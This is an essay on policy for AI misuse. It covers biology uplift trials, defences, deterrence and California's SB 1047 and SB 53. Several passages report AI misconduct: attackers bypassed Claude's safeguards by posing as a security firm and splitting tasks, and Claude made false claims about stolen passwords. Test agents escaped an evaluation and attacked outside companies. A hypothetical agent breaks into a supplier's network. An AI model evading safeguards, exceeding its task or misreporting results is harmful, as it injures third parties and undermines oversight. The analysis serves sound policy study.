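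Poor laboratory technique may explain fewer of the failures in the DNA assembly task than the results first suggested. Of the 56 participants with AI who had apparently chosen the right materials, only 12 (21%) succeeded. But the notebooks showed that many had also asked for several wrong materials, and then used those. Only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. The other participants might have failed anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, and the 29 may have been the more able ones. But they also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models.

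AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did even better working alone, so the novices weren't getting all they could from them. The figure can't be applied to laboratory work, because the study tested novices on questions with right answers rather than on work with living cells. It does suggest that hands-on work is now the larger part of what holds a novice back.

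Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on that obstacle, because they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. About one novice in twenty finished the core tasks in eight weeks, with or without AI. Inexperience therefore stopped most participants, but a determined attacker could spend more than eight weeks.

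Even a large effect on novices might not raise the total danger in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a forecast about a hypothetical result: if a future trial found that AI improved novices' performance fivefold, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. Presumably they expected much of the danger to come from laboratory accidents and from people who already have the skills.

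The target also has to be much stricter than for cyberattacks. In the example above, the public accepted one successful attack every ten years. It might accept a serious break-in at a power company that often, but surely not an engineered pandemic.

Defences are slow by comparison. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was exceptionally fast, but the virus had already killed about 1.5 million people by official counts. Earlier detection would help, as would stockpiles of protective equipment, which works even against a disease nobody has identified yet. Britain's new £100 million laboratory for countering biological threats will first work on early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity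 Lab* (2026), but the laboratory has yet to show results. Eastern Eye reports another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

AISI says its figures for open-weight models, which give cyber defenders 4 to 7 months, apply only to hacking, so biological defenders may not have the same amount of time. Even if they did, the Covid vaccine took longer than that, and its developers knew which virus they were fighting.

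Limits on frontier models would not address every danger either. Researchers can design biological sequences with small specialised models, which need far less computing power than a chatbot. In August, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that 16 genomes designed with such models had become working viruses that kill bacteria. Experts did that work, so it is not evidence that a novice could, but a law based on the number of training operations would not cover the models they used. The same article says RAND considers no single safeguard enough and recommends restricting access to models, screening orders for the ingredients, detecting misuse, and preparing to deter and respond to attacks.

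Existing defences against a pandemic therefore fail the substitution test, because they could not reach so strict a target alone or soon. Limits on models are a necessary complement if AI adds much to the danger, which the 2025 trial did not settle. This uncertainty matters most for open-weight models. If a hosted model turns out to help people make pathogens, its developer can add filters the same day, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and the next vaccine may be most of a year away. So it makes sense to test an open-weight model with novices in a laboratory before releasing its weights, even though the trial found little effect.

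### Harm without a human misuser

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from inside one of OpenAI's evaluations, so there was no user for a ban on misuse to deter. OpenAI had not yet released the models, so limits on who could buy access to them would have made no difference either.

The substitution test still applies, but the "attempts" are now a developer's own test runs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer carries out 10,000 runs a year, that the agents escape and attack an outside company in one of every 1,000 runs, and that one attack in ten succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is again one a year. Defences alone could reduce it to 0.1 only if every company the agents might attack became ten times harder to break into. The developer could achieve the same reduction by itself if it made escapes ten times rarer.

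Timing is also worse for defenders when a model is still in a laboratory. They do not get months of warning about it, and it may be better at hacking than anything they can use to test their own systems.

Resilience did help in July, since it was Hugging Face that raised the alarm. Companies that watch their own networks closely can limit the damage from an escaped agent just as they can from a criminal, but they see the agent only after it has escaped.

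The rules that would have applied to this incident cover whether a developer's agents can reach the internet during tests, who watches them, and how quickly the developer must warn a victim. A developer can take these precautions without a law, and the embarrassment of this incident gives it good reason to. Yet OpenAI could have taken them before July, and it had kept quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of a German website that spring. Defences elsewhere are a useful second layer against accidents of this kind, but they can't replace controls inside the laboratory.

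## Whether prosecuting misuse after the fact deters it

Defences make attacks less likely to succeed, whereas prosecution is meant to stop people from attempting them. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), the economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment times its severity, so a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deters someone indifferent to risk as much as a certain fine of $100.

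Catching more offenders requires more police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, a government would therefore do best to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly. That approach would suit cybercrime, where offenders are hard to catch.

In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. When Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, the threat of much longer sentences had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending hardly changed when young people turned 18, although adult courts punish more severely. California's "three strikes" law did reduce arrests by about 20% among people who already had two strikes, but the extra years in prison probably cost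 more than the crimes they prevented. By contrast, the threat of a short but nearly certain stay in jail was very effective at making people pay overdue fines.

Suppose a hacker faces a 0.3% chance of five years in prison. The expected penalty is about 5.5 days. Raising either the chance of punishment to 3% or the sentence to 50 years would increase it to about 55 days. But few courts would impose 50 years for hacking, and Nagin's evidence suggests that criminals would pay little attention to the extra decades. There is much more room to raise the chance of punishment, because it is so low.

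Nagin's studies deal with street crime and unpaid fines, so they may not apply to hackers, but a study of online attacks supports a similar conclusion. From late 2017, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements aimed at young men looking for services that knock websites offline. The advertisements warned that using such a service was a crime. Ben Collier and colleagues found in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that the number of these attacks stopped growing in Britain during the campaign but kept growing in the United States. Many customers of these services are amateurs whom the police can plausibly threaten, while professional gangs abroad have less reason to worry.

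### How often the police catch cybercriminals

The 0.3% in the example comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the American think tank Third Way. They compared about 900 arrests for computer crime in 2016 with the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year, which gave a rate of 0.31%. Since only about one victim in six reports the crime, they thought the true rate might be closer to 0.05%. By comparison, the police cleared about 18% of property crimes and 46% of violent ones.

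The estimate is old and rough. The arrests were largely for hacking, but the complaints also included ordinary fraud committed online. The estimate also compares arrests with crimes, although one criminal can have hundreds of victims. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI arrested six people over a call-centre fraud with more than 600 American victims, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Third Way's method would give an enforcement rate of about 1% for this case, even though the police had found suspects for the whole fraud.

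If every offender had 100 victims, a million complaints would come from 10,000 offenders. Police who arrested 300 of them would have caught 3% of offenders, but Third Way's method would give a rate of 0.03%. A low arrest rate per crime can therefore still be a serious threat to someone who commits many crimes. If each crime carried an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, someone who committed 300 would have a 59% chance of being arrested at least once.

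Nobody seems to publish a reliable current figure for the chance of punishment, but enforcement still appears limited, judging by the available numbers. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2016, so arrests would have had to more than triple to keep pace. Reported losses rose 26% in a year to $20.9 billion. Federal courts sentenced only 2,590 people for crimes involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web between 2014 and 2021, or about 324 a year, according to a US Sentencing Commission report cited in TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. That figure excludes state courts.

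Britain has more fraud than any police force could handle. The Office for National Statistics estimated from a household survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than the year before. Computer misuse, which includes hacking, fell by 32% to about 692,000 incidents.

The FBI classed 22,364 of its 2025 complaints as related to AI. They made up about 2% of all complaints and, at $893 million, about 4% of losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. The FBI probably undercounts these cases, since victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. TechTarget reports that KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training and so has an interest in a high number, found AI-generated elements in about 86% of phishing emails. And a criminal who used AI to correct his spelling might have committed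 the same fraud without it.

### What protects offenders from punishment

To punish a hacker, the authorities have to identify, arrest and convict him. If they identify 20% of hackers, arrest half of those and convict 90% of the people they arrest, a hacker has a 9% chance of being punished. If they can't arrest anyone, the chance is zero, even if they identify every hacker.

Identifying the attacker, which investigators call **attribution**, is hard because attackers can spread their servers across several countries that don't cooperate. Many victims keep too few network records to support a prosecution. Many countries also don't require companies to retain data, so evidence can be gone before investigators ask for it.

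AI could make attribution easier or harder. The developer of a hosted model may have a record of the attacker's requests and payments, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such record with a developer. A law could require developers to keep these records and hand them over under court order. This would be an upstream rule, but its purpose would be to help prosecute misuse.

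Even when investigators know who an attacker is, they may be unable to arrest him where he lives. In May 2024 American prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev, whom they accuse of running LockBit, a gang whose ransomware has brought in over $500 million. He is believed to be in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Most of the convictions TechTarget lists are of lower-ranking criminals in countries that cooperate. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms for several groups, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in May 2026 after Georgia extradited him.

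Treaties could help, but they are slow to take effect. By mid-2026 only three countries had ratified the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which needs 40 ratifications. In the meantime, police can take down ransomware gangs' servers. An international operation did this to LockBit in February 2024, and ransom payments to the group fell by 79% in the following months. But the number of ransomware groups claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025. The operation badly hurt LockBit but didn't make ransomware as a whole look unattractive to criminals.

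Prosecution is even less likely to deter people who work for a government. North Korea's Lazarus Group stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and its members are more likely to fear their own government than an American indictment. A foreign government might respond to sanctions or diplomatic pressure, but those are tools of foreign policy rather than criminal law.

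The best-known case of state-backed misuse of AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

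The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a legitimate security firm and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then explored the targets' networks, found weak points, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

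If that version of events is right, Anthropic's monitoring ended the group's use of its accounts. The company closed the accounts, warned the targets and informed the authorities, but it reported no arrests. An indictment might still have diplomatic value, but it is unlikely to deter a spy who never leaves China. Monitoring also has limits, because the group could switch to another company's model.

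Other offenders don't fear punishment at all, such as a terrorist who expects to die in his attack. This matters most for biological weapons, because a single such person could do enormous damage. Laws against preparing an attack are still useful, because the police may catch him before he carries it out. Teenage hackers are a less extreme example. One study in Nagin's review found that young men knew they were more likely to go to jail once the law treated them as adults, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

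AI lets one person commit far more crimes, but the punishment can't grow in proportion. Suppose a swindler without AI commits 10 frauds a year at $2,000 each and faces a 10% chance of a five-year sentence. He gains $20,000, and his expected sentence is six months. With AI, he commits 1,000 frauds and gains $2 million. Even if the extra victims raise his chance of punishment to 50% and the judge doubles the sentence to ten years, his expected sentence is five years, so it has risen tenfold while his gain has risen a hundredfold.

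In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Work on this scale would once have needed a team. But a lone offender is also a better target for the police, because one arrest would stop the whole campaign.

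### Where prosecution works

Prosecution works best when a harm is frequent, traceable and possible to compensate. Frequent crimes give the police practice and let would-be offenders see that others get caught. If the offender can be traced, the threat of prosecution is credible, and if a court can compensate the victim, it matters less that the law acts only after the harm is done.

Intimate images made without consent meet some of these conditions. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish such images of an identifiable person, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. The offender is often a classmate or former partner, so the police may be able to find them easily. Compensation is harder, because money doesn't undo the humiliation and copies spread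 quickly. Since May 2026, the law has therefore also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

Authorities can also pursue the services that make the abuse easy. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that use AI to undress people in photographs. Within a year, 10 of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Other sites can replace them, but suing one popular site may prevent more abuse than prosecuting one customer.

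Courts have punished users severely for the worst images. In October 2024 a British court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. An undercover officer was able to find him because he had sold images online.

Prosecutors' record against AI-enabled deception is mixed. In September 2024 federal prosecutors charged a North Carolina musician, Michael Smith, with using AI-generated songs and automated accounts to collect more than $10 million in streaming royalties. The payments could be traced, and the money had come from identifiable companies. But tracing a suspect does not guarantee a conviction. In January 2024 Steven Kramer, a political consultant, sent New Hampshire voters calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Investigators found him within weeks and the Federal Communications Commission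 fined him $6 million, but in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the state's election laws did not apply because the national party had not recognised the primary.

AI may help the police by drawing less competent criminals into cybercrime. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man with no background in computing who had used chatbots to write ransomware. He received a suspended sentence. People like him have no gang or foreign protector and little idea how to hide, so the threat of arrest could deter many of them.

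With fraud, acting quickly sometimes matters more than punishing the offender. If victims report a transfer soon enough, the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money. In 2025 it did so in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. That was 58% of the money in those cases, but only about 3% of all reported losses. Another programme warned 3,780 people who were losing money in cryptocurrency scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were victims. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. Both programmes depend on information about the fraud, but they can act before anyone is arrested.

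More money and cooperation can also produce more arrests. Since 2022 the FBI and Indian police have made more than 475 arrests in 27 joint operations, about 175 of them in 2025. The operations targeted call-centre fraud, which still cost Americans more than $2.9 billion that year, but they show that foreign offenders can be caught when the country they operate from helps, as India did. a16z, which wants better-funded enforcement agencies, concedes that liability rules are "paper tigers" without such agencies.

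### Harm that nobody intended

Criminal law is hardest to apply when an AI agent does damage that nobody told it to do. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to test the hospital's network, and the agent also breaks into a supplier's. The agent can't be a defendant, because it isn't a legal person. The main American computer-crime statute generally requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict the hospital, which asked only for a legal test, or the developer, which asked for nothing. The attack on Hugging Face raised the same difficulty, except that the developer was running the agents itself.

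Legislators could make carelessness a crime, as the Clean Water Act already does for some kinds of pollution. But a court can judge a company careless only against some standard, such as keeping test agents off the internet or watching them while they run. If a legislature wrote that standard down so that companies knew what to do, it would be writing an upstream rule.

The supplier could instead sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the legal economist Steven Shavell compared such lawsuits with safety rules that apply in advance. Liability has an advantage if companies understand the risks better than officials do. It is also usually cheaper to run, because the courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation has an advantage if companies could not pay for all the harm they might cause, or might escape a lawsuit. Shavell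 argued that the two often work best together.

Developers know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. But victims may never learn which model an attacker used, so developers can more easily escape lawsuits. A large developer can probably pay what it owes for ordinary accidents but may not be able to for catastrophes. Shavell later called this inability to pay the **judgment-proof problem**.

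A developer that expects to pay for only part of the damage it causes has too little reason to take precautions. If a firm worth $10 billion causes $1 trillion of harm, for example, lawsuits can recover at most 1% of that amount, because the firm has no more money to take. A prosecutor could threaten executives with prison, but would have to prove that they were personally at fault.

The threat of damages deters small developers least, because they can't pay more than they are worth, and these are the developers a16z most wants to protect from regulation. A cap on damages, which a16z also suggests, would create the same problem for rich companies. With a cap of $10 billion, a developer worth $1 trillion would have no more reason to prevent a catastrophe than one worth $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents, since the insurer could insist on precautions, but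 no insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion.

Criminals can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what a court orders. In August 2025, a federal court sentenced Noah Urban, a member of the hacking group Scattered Spider, to 10 years in prison and ordered him to repay $13 million, but his victims are unlikely to receive much of it.

The table gives a rough judgement of how well the threat of prosecution or a lawsuit is likely to deter different harms.

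| Harm | Likely deterrence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images made by someone the victim knows | Works well if the police take complaints seriously | The offender is easy to find and has a reputation to lose |
| Fraud within one country | Works well for large cases, partly for small ones | Payments leave a trail, but the police can't investigate millions of small frauds |
| Hacking by local amateurs | Works partly | They are within reach, but the young may ignore the risk |
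| Fraud run from a country that cooperates | Works partly | Joint operations lead to arrests, but cover few of the cases |
| Ransomware run from a country that won't extradite | Barely works | Police can disrupt a gang, but rarely arrest its leaders |
| State-backed espionage | Barely works | A government protects the offenders |
| Biological attack | Barely works | The attacker may not fear punishment, and no court can compensate the dead |
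| Break-in by an AI agent without instructions | Criminal law barely works; lawsuits work partly | Nobody intended the crime, but a victim can sue for negligence |
| Accident that costs more than the developer is worth | Barely works | The developer can't lose more than it has |

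## What companies did when California proposed rules for model developers

In 2024 California tried to combine lawsuits with safety rules, as Shavell recommends. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the developers of the largest models to take certain precautions and made it easier to hold them liable if they took too few. The state senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, but much of the industry opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. Companies had put their objections to the first bill in writing, so their reaction to the second is a test of whether those objections were sincere.

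### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The final bill also covered versions fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of at least $10 million, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares state and foreign AI laws.

Under the proposed rules, before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could help cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents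 within 72 hours. The rules gave legal protection to employees who reported dangers and required companies that rented out large computing clusters to identify their customers.

The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) explained in a letter to Newsom that a developer's liability after an accident would depend partly on the quality of its protocol. That gave companies a reason to write a good protocol, even though the state did not dictate its contents.

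Wiener changed the bill several times. By July he had added the $100 million minimum, which he described as a way to avoid catching startups by accident (Wiener, 2024). In August he dropped a planned state agency, the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and removed a clause that would have made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's risks. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

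### The letters against the bill

OpenAI objected to California, rather than the federal government, making the rules. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that federal agencies should deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks because these are matters of national security. It feared that states would compete with the federal government for the few available experts, and that companies would leave California. It accepted state laws on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

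Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the state board that would oversee them only to argue that the federal government should handle such things, and it did not call the protocols, the audits or the shutdown duty bad ideas. Wiener also dismissed the threat that companies would leave California as a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reports, because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians.

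OpenAI's objection assumed that the federal government would act, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which complained that SB 1047 would duplicate federal efforts. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition of 14 trade groups and business associations, assured Newsom that the federal government was already taking action. Much of that action rested on President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked less than four months after the veto. Wiener had already pointed out that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

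Other opponents objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Meta's Rob Sherman argued in June that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to the political newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The venture capitalists' association, NVCA (2024), complained that developers would have to prevent any foreseeable harm, even harm the model did not directly cause.

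The California Chamber gave the example of someone fine-tuning a model on biological weapons data that the original developer had never used, and said the developer might be held responsible for the result. The coalition compared this to making an engine manufacturer guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around its engine. The problem is real for open-weight models. But by September the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, as the coalition acknowledged elsewhere in the same letter. A court would normally ask whether the developer could have foreseen the misuse and prevented it at a reasonable cost.

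Y Combinator, which funds young startups, warned in a letter signed by more than 130 founders that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The warning referred to the bill's perjury clause. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the clause because it feared that executives would have to swear to vague predictions, but it conceded that perjury requires wilful conduct (a16z, 2024). Honestly failing to foresee misuse would therefore not have been a crime, but Wiener still removed the clause.

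Meta, Y Combinator, a16z and the U.S. Chamber all argued that the bill would discourage open models. They were concerned partly about the shutdown duty, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. a16z read the early August text as requiring developers to do so. By the time of the veto, the duty covered only models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The risk of liability remained, and it would have burdened open models more than closed ones.

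Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, and Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models anyway, though the bill might have put American developers further behind.

Several opponents thought the evidence of danger was too weak. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the harms "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. No such case has been reported since. Anthropic had told Newsom that serious misuse in computing and biology might be possible within one to three years. The espionage campaign it disclosed 15 months later bears out the computing part of that forecast.

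The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta raised a more practical objection, that no agreed benchmarks existed for the tests the bill required. a16z said the same about audits. Anthropic agreed that the science was young but concluded that the law should require a safety process without prescribing the details, and make companies bear some of the consequences if the process failed.

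The last group of objections came closest to arguing that the law should punish misuse instead of regulating models. a16z pointed out that federal law already bans biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a law on AI would add little. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta had launched, asked legislators to focus on how people use models, especially dangerous uses. *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a coalition letter that the R Street Institute published, called the focus on development "instead of misuse" the bill's fundamental problem. To satisfy these opponents, an amendment would have had to replace the bill's focus on model development.

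Some objections were also hard to satisfy together. The California Chamber complained that SB 1047 reached far beyond large developers, and also that it let developers build cheaper but dangerous models "unchecked". Raising the threshold would have addressed the first complaint but made the second worse.

a16z predicted that the thresholds would soon catch large numbers of startups, because the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose best model took 10^25 operations would pass 10^26 in about 20 months. But in May 2026, almost two years later, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26, all from OpenAI or Elon Musk's xAI, according to CSIS. Epoch's count is probably too low, since many developers no longer publish such figures. Still, neither of those companies is the seven-person startup that a16z worries about.

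Almost nobody in the industry mentioned resilience. OpenAI, Anthropic, a16z and the U.S. Chamber did not suggest that better-defended hospitals or power grids could serve the bill's purpose, and neither did Meta, Google or Y Combinator in the passages that newspapers quoted. Google's best-known statement was that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Only the California Chamber's coalition came close, arguing that the bill would hold back AI technologies that could protect Californians against dangerous models built elsewhere, but it did not ask the state to fund that protection. When companies later offered resilience as an alternative to regulation, they were making an argument that the industry had barely used in its biggest fight over a state AI bill.

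Anthropic was the exception among the large developers. It offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and after he adopted many of its changes, it wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It remained uneasy about the audits, the attorney general's power to act before harm, and the duties on cloud providers. Its opposition shrank as Wiener met its demands, which is roughly what one would expect if its stated objections were sincere. A critic could answer that Anthropic helped to weaken the bill before giving it only lukewarm approval. Anthropic had also told Newsom that companies like itself could manage the burden, which fits the suspicion that it wanted rules its rivals would find harder to meet.

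### Newsom's veto

One of the governor's reasons for vetoing SB 1047 supports regulating how people use models. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. By this reasoning, a tool that reads X-rays deserves more scrutiny than a chatbot that writes birthday cards, even if both run on the same model.

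But he also complained that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The public could therefore feel safer than it was. If he was right, the remedy was to extend upstream rules to more developers, the opposite of what most of the bill's opponents wanted.

Newsom did not contradict himself, because a single law could do both. But neither complaint explains well why no law was better than this one. The legislature could have regulated the largest models first and added others later. The setting is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot outside any setting a regulator would call high-risk.

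Newsom rejected two of the industry's other arguments. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before protecting people. He wanted both proactive safeguards and severe consequences for bad actors, so enforcement would complement rules on developers.

Newsom may have given in to an important industry. He began the argument in his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had told the Los Angeles Times that the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was". A kinder reading is that the bill was unusually strict. Experts told CSIS that even Europeans who favoured AI safety rules would have found it too burdensome, and Newsom asked a group of researchers to help design something better.

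### What survived in SB 53

The researchers published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the group's three leaders, had opposed SB 1047, but the report recommended greater transparency, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation of models. Wiener built SB 53 around the first two recommendations.

| Subject | SB 1047, final version | SB 53 |
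|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; firms that fine-tune them on a large scale; computing providers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted version | Kept |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Dropped |
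| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch off models it controls | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped; developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Kept, but within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Harms in view | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
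| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Kept |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Kept |

SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's duties to disclose information to the public and the state, but dropped most of those that could stop a model. For a developer with a $100 million model, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar move from liability to transparency in other states' bills, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047.

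Legislators hesitated most over audits. In July 2025 they added a requirement to hire outside evaluators to SB 53, then removed it before the final vote. Whistleblower protection was less contested. The large companies had said little about it in their letters against SB 1047, according to The Markup, although Anthropic thought the original version was too open to abuse.

SB 53 addressed neither of Newsom's own complaints about SB 1047. It still ignores the setting in which people use a model, and it focuses even more on large developers than SB 1047 did. A draft would have told the attorney general to recommend rules for smaller developers if they began to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision. Newsom signed the law anyway. He may have decided, after reading the researchers' report, that transparency was a sensible first step. Or he may have cared less about gaps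 in coverage than about SB 1047's shutdown duty and liability, and the opposition they provoked.

### Whether the objectors changed their minds

The next table compares the objections of 2024 with the text of SB 53.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Some who raised it | Did SB 53 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington should regulate, not a state | OpenAI, both Chambers | Hardly |
| Developers would pay for others' misuse | Meta, NVCA, California Chamber | Mostly |
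| Open models would suffer | Meta, Y Combinator, a16z, U.S. Chamber | Mostly |
| Startups could not afford it | a16z, Y Combinator, U.S. Chamber | Mostly |
| The evidence or the testing standards were weak | NetChoice, Meta, a16z | Partly, since developers choose their own tests |
| The law should cover uses | a16z, AI Alliance, California Chamber | No |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement counts somewhat against the charge that Anthropic supports rules to burden small competitors, since the law exempts them from its heaviest duties. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a burdensome rule, because the company already published its own safety framework.

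Meta did not endorse SB 53 before it was signed, but afterward called it a positive step. The bill had met Meta's main objections by dropping the broad liability and the mandatory tests without agreed standards, so this reaction is consistent with Meta having sincerely held those objections. But it is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company gives up little by praising a law that has already passed.

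OpenAI's case is more revealing because SB 53 was still a state law about catastrophic risks and so did not meet the company's objection. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to safety tests with the federal government. It did not endorse SB 53, but after Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a path to harmony with federal rules. SB 53 allows the state to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, which addressed a small part of OpenAI's objection.

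On a sympathetic reading, OpenAI preferred a federal law but accepted a reasonable state law because Congress had not passed one. On a sceptical reading, its real objections in 2024 were to the liability, audits and shutdown duty, which it had not criticised in its letter and which SB 53 did not include. OpenAI's behaviour fits both readings, but it shows that the company was willing to accept state regulation if the duties were light enough.

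a16z continued to object. After the signature its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised parts of SB 53 that took account of startups but complained that it still regulated how companies develop AI. That is consistent with what the firm had written in 2024. But a16z had also listed many specific complaints, about perjury, fine-tuning, shutdown and vague standards, and resolving most of them did not win its support. A company with a sincere belief in use-based rules would behave like this, and so would an investor that opposed every rule on developers.

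In 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that it would support "an Executive Order or bill next year", perhaps one that built on federal safety standards. When a bill came the following year, the chamber opposed it.

The test has a weakness, however. Brookings finds that much of SB 53 codifies practices that the major companies already claimed to follow. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills have failed and those closest to industry practice have passed. If legislators remove every duty that a company dislikes, its eventual support is poor evidence that it objected only to details, and support for a law that still burdens the company is more informative.

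### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward's *State Level AI* (2026). Large developers published safety frameworks to comply with it, including the Anthropic framework that Zvi criticised.

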